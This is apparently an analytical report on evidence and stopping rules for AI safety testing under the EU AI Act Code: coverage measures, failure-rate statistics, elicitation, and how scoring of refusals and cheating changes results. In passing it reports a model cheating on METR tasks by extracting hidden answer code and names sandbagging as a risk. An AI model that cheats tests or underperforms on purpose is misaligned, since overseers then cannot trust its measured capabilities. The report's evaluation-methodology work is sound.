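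DeepXplore, a program by Pei and colleagues, altered inputs to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left in one picture but turned right into the guardrail in a slightly darker version. But DeepXplore searched for disagreement and neuron coverage at the same time, so its success doesn't establish that coverage is a good measure of thoroughness. Pei and colleagues noted that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many errors.

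Later evidence was mostly unfavourable to neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and reports further misbehaviour in unusual cases after coverage was complete. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network misclassified. The correlation was positive when the test set included adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, possibly because such inputs produce both unusual activity and errors.

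Yan and colleagues compared generating tests to raise coverage with a method that used the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input affect the output. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which set out to replicate their work, they found the gradient method better both at uncovering defects and at making the networks more robust.

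Researchers have tried to make the measure finer. Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that it isn't a proper coverage criterion. They hold that coverage must never fall when someone adds a test, must not depend on the order of the tests, and must have a known maximum.

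Kim and colleagues use one neuron to illustrate how adding tests can lower the variance that Neural Coverage relies on. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. The original Neural Coverage proposal was to ignore any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the result stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%.

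The missing maximum matters most for a stopping rule, because it leaves no percentage to reach. The measure's inventors advised making the value as large as possible, but Kim and colleagues reply that a developer following this advice wouldn't know when to stop. They accept that the measure could still guide programs that generate tests.

Neuron coverage with a threshold has a maximum, but testers can reach it easily and learn little from it. Dividing each neuron's range into many sections makes the maximum harder to reach, but the number of sections is arbitrary. Even full coverage would show only that every neuron had been active, or had produced a value in every section of its range, at least once, not that the outputs were right or that the model lacked a capability. This research therefore gives a standards body no internal measure it could responsibly adopt now. Most of it concerns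 networks far smaller than today's general-purpose models, so it doesn't rule out finding a measure that works for them.

### Coverage of risks, languages and tasks

Providers can also measure coverage over a list of things outside the network instead of its interior. Suppose a provider combines the four risks that the Code requires every Signatory to analyse, the 24 official languages of the EU, and two kinds of input, text and images. Testing each of the 192 combinations once gives 100% coverage.

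The value of full coverage depends on the list being covered. The official languages work well because the list is finite and the provider didn't write it. Full coverage would show that every official language was tested, but not how the model handles dialects, mixed languages or ciphers, which an attacker may prefer. Tasks are harder to cover because there is no agreed list of everything a general-purpose model can do, and any selection of benchmarks reflects what someone thought of measuring.

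Coverage of risk scenarios is harder still to measure, because the provider decides how finely to divide them. A provider that lists ten kinds of cyber-attack and tests for eight has 80% coverage, while one that treats cyber-attacks as a single scenario can run one test and claim 100%. A minimum percentage in a code would therefore reward providers for writing short, vague lists, much as the dropped performance indicators would have rewarded them for leaving weak evaluations out of their reports.

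Pezzè and Young (2007), in slides for their software testing textbook, describe coverage as a useful indicator of progress but also as "a dangerous seduction", because it is only a proxy for thoroughness. They also discuss test obligations that are impossible to satisfy, such as executing a statement that the program can never reach. Testers can remove these obligations or accept less than 100% coverage, but they can't always tell which ones are impossible. Model evaluation has a similar problem because some tests would be illegal or too dangerous to run. If a provider may exclude those tests, someone should check its reasons, or the most serious scenarios could be left out of the coverage figure.

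### Scenario coverage for automated vehicles

The car industry has also had to deal with incomplete lists. Its standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that hit a white trailer because the system failed to recognise it against a bright sky. This could have happened without any faulty component, because the system met a situation it couldn't handle.

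ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the vehicle, or restrict its use, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from those is low enough. Full coverage of the known scenarios would show how the vehicle handles those scenarios under the conditions tested. For the unknown ones, the standard relies on other evidence, such as long distances driven without a serious failure.

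This is the closest of the three precedents to what an AI provider needs, because it treats the incompleteness of the list as part of the problem. The Code's requirement of open-ended testing serves a similar purpose. But a developer can restrict a vehicle to certain roads, speeds and weather, and then vary those conditions systematically in testing. A provider can't confine a general-purpose model in the same way once other companies have built it into their products. People who want to misuse a model also look for the cases that the tests missed, whereas conditions such as fog don't adapt to a car's sensors.

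### Completion criteria in the ISO/IEC standards

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards puts completion criteria in the test plan. Part 4 defines coverage as N/T × 100%, where T is the number of items the testers have identified and N is the number they have tested. The project chooses the technique and the required percentage. T counts only identified items, so a risk nobody has thought of can't lower the coverage result.

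A 2020 technical report in the series, 29119-11, covers AI-based systems and describes neuron coverage and related measures, but only as guidance. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series applies the 29119 approach to AI testing and also seems to leave the stopping point to the tester's plan. Requiring a written completion criterion before testing starts would still improve on Article 55 of the AI Act. As with the prior thresholds in Article 9(8), the provider couldn't loosen the criterion afterwards, but it could choose an undemanding one.

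### Coverage as a check for omissions

The AI Office could already use coverage in a modest way. An official can compare a Signatory's risk scenarios with the evaluation results in its Model Report. If one scenario has the model helping to attack a water supply and no evaluation bears on it, the official can identify the gap in testing without a theory of neural networks. At least one relevant evaluation for each scenario would be a reasonable minimum, provided that nobody treats meeting it as proof that the testing is sufficient.

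Aviation engineers can go further because they have two lists, the requirements and the parts of the code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe how engineers first derive tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests executed. Code that no test has reached may indicate a missing test, a requirement that nobody wrote down or a function that nobody intended. For an AI model, neuron coverage would have to expose omissions in the same way, but an inactive neuron doesn't point to any particular missing risk.

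A provider therefore has to use other sources, such as open-ended testing, outside researchers and incidents after release, to find out what its list omits. If a researcher discovers a kind of attack that was on nobody's list, the provider can add it to its own, and coverage then falls below 100% until the provider has run the new tests. The model was equally vulnerable to that attack before the discovery, when coverage was complete.

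## How many tests are needed to bound a rare failure

Even with a complete list of risks, a provider would not know how many times to test for each one. Suppose it has tried many times to get a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent and has never succeeded. The failure may be impossible, or it may be too rare to have shown up. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often the failure happens if the testers chose their requests suitably.

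### The limit after a clean run

Let p be the share of requests on which the model fails. If testers draw one request at random, the model passes with probability 1 − p. If they draw n requests independently, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a long clean run is evidence against large values of p. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

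> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

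According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, while typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands. A provider that claims a failure rate below one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. At a billion requests a day, a realistic figure for a popular service, that claim would still be true if the model failed almost a thousand times a day.

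A thousand failures a day is probably tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but probably not if they are working instructions for a weapon, even though most of those instructions would reach people who have no use for them.

The 95% describes the test method. If the true failure rate were one in a million or higher, a clean run of three million trials would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test. For example, someone who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely should, after n clean trials, give only about even odds that the next n will also be clean. A service with a billion requests a day handles its next three million in a little over four minutes.

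If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A provider that wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below one in a million therefore needs about 4.7 million trials, and it should choose that number before it starts. If it repairs the model after the failure, the earlier trials strictly no longer count, because they were trials of a different model.

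### What researchers on aircraft and cars concluded

Butler and Finelli illustrated this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) with a system whose chance of failure during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take, on average, more than a million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

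Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

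Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to much the same conclusion, although they thought that testing could give accurate predictions for more modest goals. They showed the diminishing returns of testing with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the expected time. Testing reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause failures.

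Littlewood and Strigini also questioned the assumption that a repair only removes a fault. A bad repair can introduce a new one, and they saw no way to rule this out except by running the software for a long time again. The problem is probably worse for AI models, because providers usually repair them with more training, which can change behaviour unrelated to the original failure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do better, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety and that developers would need other methods. ISO 21448 relies partly on long distances driven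 without a serious failure, and the calculation limits what carmakers can infer from that evidence.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so matters for reducing risk. Because it won't be practical in every case, he thinks standards are unlikely to make it an explicit objective, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

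AI providers can test faster than aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli noted that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aviation target. A language model receives inputs far more often than that, but its provider can run thousands of copies in parallel and so can easily test three million requests.

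Judging the answers is harder than generating them. At one minute each, three million answers would take human experts 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. An automatic grader can screen the answers first, so that experts check only the ones it flags. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, experts have 3,000 answers to check, which takes about 50 hours. If it also misses a tenth of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 1 to about 1.1 in a million. So for failures that a program can recognise fairly well, a provider could support a claim of one in a million. But nobody knows how many failures the grader misses among kinds of answer that its designers never thought of.

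### The proposal for statistically valid testing

While the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) proposed making this sort of testing compulsory. It criticised the draft for demanding large amounts of documentation without defining any level of quality that a test could check. Under its proposal, every conformity assessment would require a precise definition of the application, minimum performance requirements and a test on independent random samples.

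The definition has to be exact enough for someone to draw samples from it. Nessler and colleagues accept that nobody can write down a probability distribution for all the situations an AI system will meet. They ask instead for a description of how to gather a random case, clear enough that outside experts would understand it the same way. For a medical system, the description would include the X-ray machine's specification and the patients' positioning and ethnicity.

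The minimum requirements come from the risk analysis. In conventional engineering, an analyst estimates how likely a component is to fail and then works out the consequences. Nessler and colleagues reverse this order. The analyst first decides how much risk is acceptable, then derives the highest failure rate the model may have and tests whether the model stays below it.

They require testers to draw the samples after training has finished and to keep them secret from the developers. They reject fixed test sets for certification because a company with money at stake would eventually let information about the set leak into training. They also admit that high confidence can require a great many samples, and consider the effort unavoidable for many applications.

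Article 9(8) of the Act adopts a small part of this proposal for high-risk systems. It requires metrics and thresholds to be fixed in advance, but it doesn't require random samples. Article 55, on general-purpose models, requires neither. For a system that reads X-rays, the proposal seems right to methodologists and practical enough for hospitals, which can supply new images, but a general-purpose model is a much harder case.

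### Why general-purpose models fit the proposal badly

Testers have no agreed distribution of use to sample from. A provider can draw on its logs, but programmers, schoolchildren and call centres use the same model in very different ways, and the provider may see little of how it is used in other companies' products. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Similarly, an average failure rate across all of a model's users may not match the rate that any of them experiences.

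Even with perfect logs, a large random sample may contain too few dangerous requests to show that the model rarely fails on them. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with something seriously harmful, and the provider tests three million requests drawn at random from its logs. About 30 of them will be dangerous. If the model handles all 30 correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for dangerous requests is still 9.5%.

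The provider would do better to sample the dangerous requests separately. If 3,000 of them produce no failures, the upper limit on that group's failure rate falls to 0.1%. Multiplied by the group's share of one in 100,000, this gives at most one dangerous failure in 100 million requests. Random sampling would have taken 300 million requests to reach the same result. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more often from critical regions and correct for it in the calculation, as long as a sound mathematical argument supports the adjustment.

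But the correction depends on the share of dangerous requests staying the same. If a new feature makes the model more useful to criminals and the share rises tenfold, the overall limit also rises tenfold, even though the model's answers haven't changed. The kind of use can also change, for instance when customers connect the model to tools that didn't exist when it was tested.

The most serious objection is that people trying to make the model fail don't draw requests at random. They change the wording after each refusal, and when something works they may tell others. A phrase that ordinary users would type once in a trillion requests barely changes the failure rate measured on random prompts, but it matters a great deal once someone has published it. Nessler and colleagues think testers can measure how an assistant responds to typical first prompts, but they concede that a test on random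 prompts does not predict how well it withstands deliberate attack.

One proposal is to limit the legal requirement to outputs that the user did not want, such as unprompted unethical advice from an assistant. This makes the requirement testable by excluding most of the misuse that Article 55 is about. It might be better to use random sampling for accidental failures in ordinary use, where its assumptions roughly hold, and to search deliberately for failures that an attacker would look for.

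### When test items are not independent

The formula for a clean run also assumes each trial adds new information. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few thousand templates and generating variants from each. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, three million prompts from 3,000 templates count as only 3,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

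Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a common method in the social sciences, to language model evaluation. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if one repeated the test with other questions. The usual formula treats all questions as independent, while the clustered version accounts for correlation between questions from the same source, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the usual one. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those questions gave about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

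Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger hypothetical population and that the clusters are independent. Test authors rarely choose questions that way. His formula also breaks down when the model never fails, which is the case where safety testers need it most. All the scores are then identical, so both the clustered and unclustered standard errors are zero, which would suggest perfect certainty after only ten questions. When there are no failures, it is safer to use the zero-failure formula, with the number of sources rather than prompts as the sample size.

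A software library, *evalci* (2026), now applies Miller's methods to tables of evaluation results. Later research has focused more on cases where the methods fail. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems from a collection with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten variants from each of ten templates.

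The textbook adjustment divides the number of problems by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten variants and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the 100 problems count as about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in only 51% of Qiu's repeated draws. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. With 40 programming tasks from a single software project, the clustered method's intervals never contained the true score, because the variation between projects can't be estimated from one project.

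Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier evaluations and widens the intervals accordingly. This brought their coverage close to 95% for a model's average success rate, but not for the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds, which is often the more relevant figure when an attacker can try again. A provider could still learn from the method, before spending any money, that a hundred new variants may be less useful than five new templates.

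### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test with no failures provides more information than the number of passes. A model might refuse two requests when each is tried once, yet comply with one of them once in a thousand attempts and with the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call the probability of compliance a request's elicitation probability, and they use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among many more requests.

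The method assumes that these extremes grow in a regular way. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumption, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, first to about 2.7 and then to about 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should then elicit the failure between 1% and 2% of the time, although nobody has tested that many requests or seen a single failure.

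Jones and colleagues transform the trend into a straight line and fit it to the ten highest values in the test. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from at most 1,000 of these requests with results from up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour.

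A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test run with no failures gives no forecast by itself. The larger weakness is that most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, they had to sample each request at least 100 times and could only run a smaller experiment. Its forecasts were still reasonably accurate.

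The forecasts rely on the same problematic assumptions about use as statistically valid testing. Jones and colleagues draw the test requests and the real ones from the same distribution and consider only attackers who don't adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean covering a million times as many. They think the trend would probably continue that far, but they haven't shown it. A high forecast gives a provider good reason to keep testing or add safeguards, but a low one is a weaker reason to stop, because about a third of the forecasts were too low even under favourable conditions.

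### Ten runs on a simulated network

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are too expensive to run thousands of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

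The success rate seems to have doubled within weeks, but ten attempts with each version are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

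The usual textbook interval is even less suitable here. For 3 out of 10 it runs from about 2% to 58%, and for 0 out of 10 it has zero width. It relies on the central limit theorem, and therefore on large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that such intervals are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends other methods, some of them Bayesian, that are just as easy to apply.

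AISI had other reasons to believe that the newer version was better. The newer version completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI also records the number of steps completed in each attempt, which gives more information than success or failure alone. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, six more than the next best model.

The usefulness of ten attempts also depends on the claim, because small samples can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. If a provider had claimed that its model couldn't complete the attack, one success would have refuted it. Three successes are enough to reject a claim that the success rate is below 5%, because the interval starts at 7%. But no result from ten attempts could have supported that claim. Even with no successes, the 95% upper limit would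 have been 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 attempts without a success.

These intervals also apply only to repeated attempts on one network under AISI's conditions. The network had no active defenders, and the model could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI expected it to do better with more. This is an extreme form of Qiu's problem, because all the items come from one source. A thousand more attempts would narrow the interval for this network but would not show how the model performs on others.

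AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks has a similar gap. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the share that the model can solve might still be as low as 61%, which is one minus the zero-failure limit. AISI names the small number of long tasks as a source of uncertainty.

### A trial that found no difference

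Small samples are a particular problem when a study finds no effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

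Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it, so a provider could not cite them as proof that its model gives novices no help.

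The trial had too few successes to tell these apart. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without the models and 40% with them, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

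Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It gave an estimated increase of 1.4 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and about an 85% probability of some increase. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is best read as showing a modest benefit that may be zero, and an increase of more than 2.6 times is unlikely.

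Whether this is reassuring depends on a limit that must be set beforehand. The pooled estimate would meet a provider's testing goal of showing that uplift is less than threefold, although the analysis was not planned in advance, but it would not meet a goal of showing less than a doubling. Assuming that the models made no difference and that 6.6% of people succeed either way, a trial would need roughly 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling with 95% confidence, almost five times as many as took part. Tests of equivalence between two AI models raise the same issue.

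A larger sample would not have removed the trial's other limits. The participants were novices, who may not notice when a model gives them a wrong DNA sequence, and 40% of the group with language models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, in which people use newer models with better tools. The models in use also changed during the eight-week trial, as participants began using the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

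## When the search for capabilities and safeguard failures has gone far enough

The biology trial measured how much mid-2025 language models helped novices on average. In much of the testing that the Code requires, the provider is looking for the most its model can do when skilled people use it, or for the point where a safeguard is weakest. A random sample is a poor way to find either.

Test results for dangerous capabilities are lower bounds on what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests of a model released in September 2026, describes them this way because other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A surveyor estimating a lake's average depth can measure a few hundred random points and stop when the estimate is precise enough, but one looking for the greatest depth can only report the deepest point found so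 far, which more measurements may raise but can't lower.

Finding a capability or safeguard failure shows that it exists, but how much a failed search shows depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can carry out a certain attack. If the search had a 90% chance of revealing the ability when it exists, a failed search reduces the provider's estimate to 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of revealing it, the estimate is still 44%.

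Providers rarely know how good their search is, but they could measure it. One team could train a copy of the model to show a chosen ability only under certain conditions, and a second team could try to find the ability without knowing those conditions. Software testers sometimes plant known bugs in a program for the same reason.

### What the Code requires of the search

The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter outlines concrete state-of-the-art practices. Appendices 3.2 to 3.4 contain the chapter's requirements for searching for capabilities and safeguard failures.

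Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" means that a provider has to find out what competent people could probably get from the model, not everything that is theoretically possible.

Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation, where a poor test setup hides an ability, and of deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). The suggested techniques include giving the model more computation per task, better tools, better prompts and further training.

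The requirement to "minimise" the risk sets no clear stopping point, because another week of work on prompts might always reduce it a little. But the appendix also requires the provider, at a minimum, to match both the attackers in its scenario and the expected context of use. If the provider plans to sell the model inside a coding agent that can run programs, it can't test only a version that answers questions. The same applies if customers already use similar models in this way and the provider can't rule out that they will do so with its own.

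Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning (the chain of thought) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. They also need time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

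The 20 days are not a fixed minimum. A team that reruns a familiar set of questions may need less time, while the laboratory work alone took eight weeks in the biology trial. The figure counts days rather than people or hours, so one tester and a team of thirty could both claim to have met it. The appendix also does not specify whether a team may run ten evaluations during the same 20 days.

Outside evaluators sometimes get much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo may have built its tests beforehand, so the comparison with 20 days isn't exact. But OpenAI says Apollo gave the short testing period as one reason its results were weak evidence.

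Developers also report very different amounts of elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight of them reported about their 2025 models with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic reported results from five attempts per task in a virology test, OpenAI from twelve in hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 in its cybersecurity tests. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done elicitation that they did not report, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give a low score.

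### How setup and scoring change the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. It isn't a safety test, but it shows how much a test setup can affect scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes inputs to a model, keeps its records and carries out its actions. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that less is lost.

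OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings that best match real use. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness because it gives models from all companies the same conditions, and it now publishes both results. The higher score is the relevant one for Appendix 3.2, because OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

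OpenAI investigated the low scores because they were puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. Its engineers read the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. A provider has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a low score makes release easier. The engineering support in Appendix 3.4 is therefore important. An official could also ask whether a low result is consistent with the model's performance on other tasks.

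Scoring can change a result just as much, even when every run stays the same. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. During its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

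| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer that would not exist outside the test. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

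A provider with a risk tier at 40 hours could use the same test results to report that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the tier or far above it, depending on how it scored cheating. It should therefore fix both the scoring rule for cheating and the sample size before it sees the results. For a hacking scenario, there is also an argument for examining the cheating separately, because breaking into the test environment is itself a form of hacking.

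Refusals raise a similar problem, because testers can't tell whether a model that declines to answer a question about laboratory work knows the answer. For its main biological tests of Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which it describes as a conservative upper bound. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. Another 16 answers were refusals or deliberately incomplete. Counting those as correct raised the score to 90.00%, which moved Astra from below the indicative threshold of 80% to above it.

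SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, excludes refusals from its own scores for Astra. On the 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The method assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the others. This may be wrong, because a model probably refuses the most sensitive questions most often.

The choice affected whether Astra was above the threshold on only one of OpenAI's four tests of this kind. Astra was above it on two others and below it on the fourth either way. But the adjustment makes models harder to compare, because a model trained to refuse more often gets a higher adjusted score without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its results mostly to this effect.

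Testers can avoid much of the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. OpenAI did this for its tests of more advanced biological capabilities. Even that version does not always show the model's full capability. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher result.

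*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that counting refusals as successes is a choice about which error to prefer, and that deciding when to stop testing is also partly a value judgement. Lena finds OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical one. That seems slightly harsh, because OpenAI explained its reason and published both scores, so readers who disagree can use the other score. Her point applies more strongly to decisions that leave no alternative result to compare, such as ending a search after three weeks instead of six.

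### Repeated attempts

Someone who tries to misuse a model can usually try more than once. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. As in the calculation for a clean run, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a safeguard that works 99% of the time will probably fail at least once in 100 attempts.

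| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

By the same figures, a provider that makes five attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing a success that an attacker with 300 attempts would almost certainly achieve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported making five, twelve and fifty attempts, respectively, in some of their tests, so those searches differed greatly in thoroughness.

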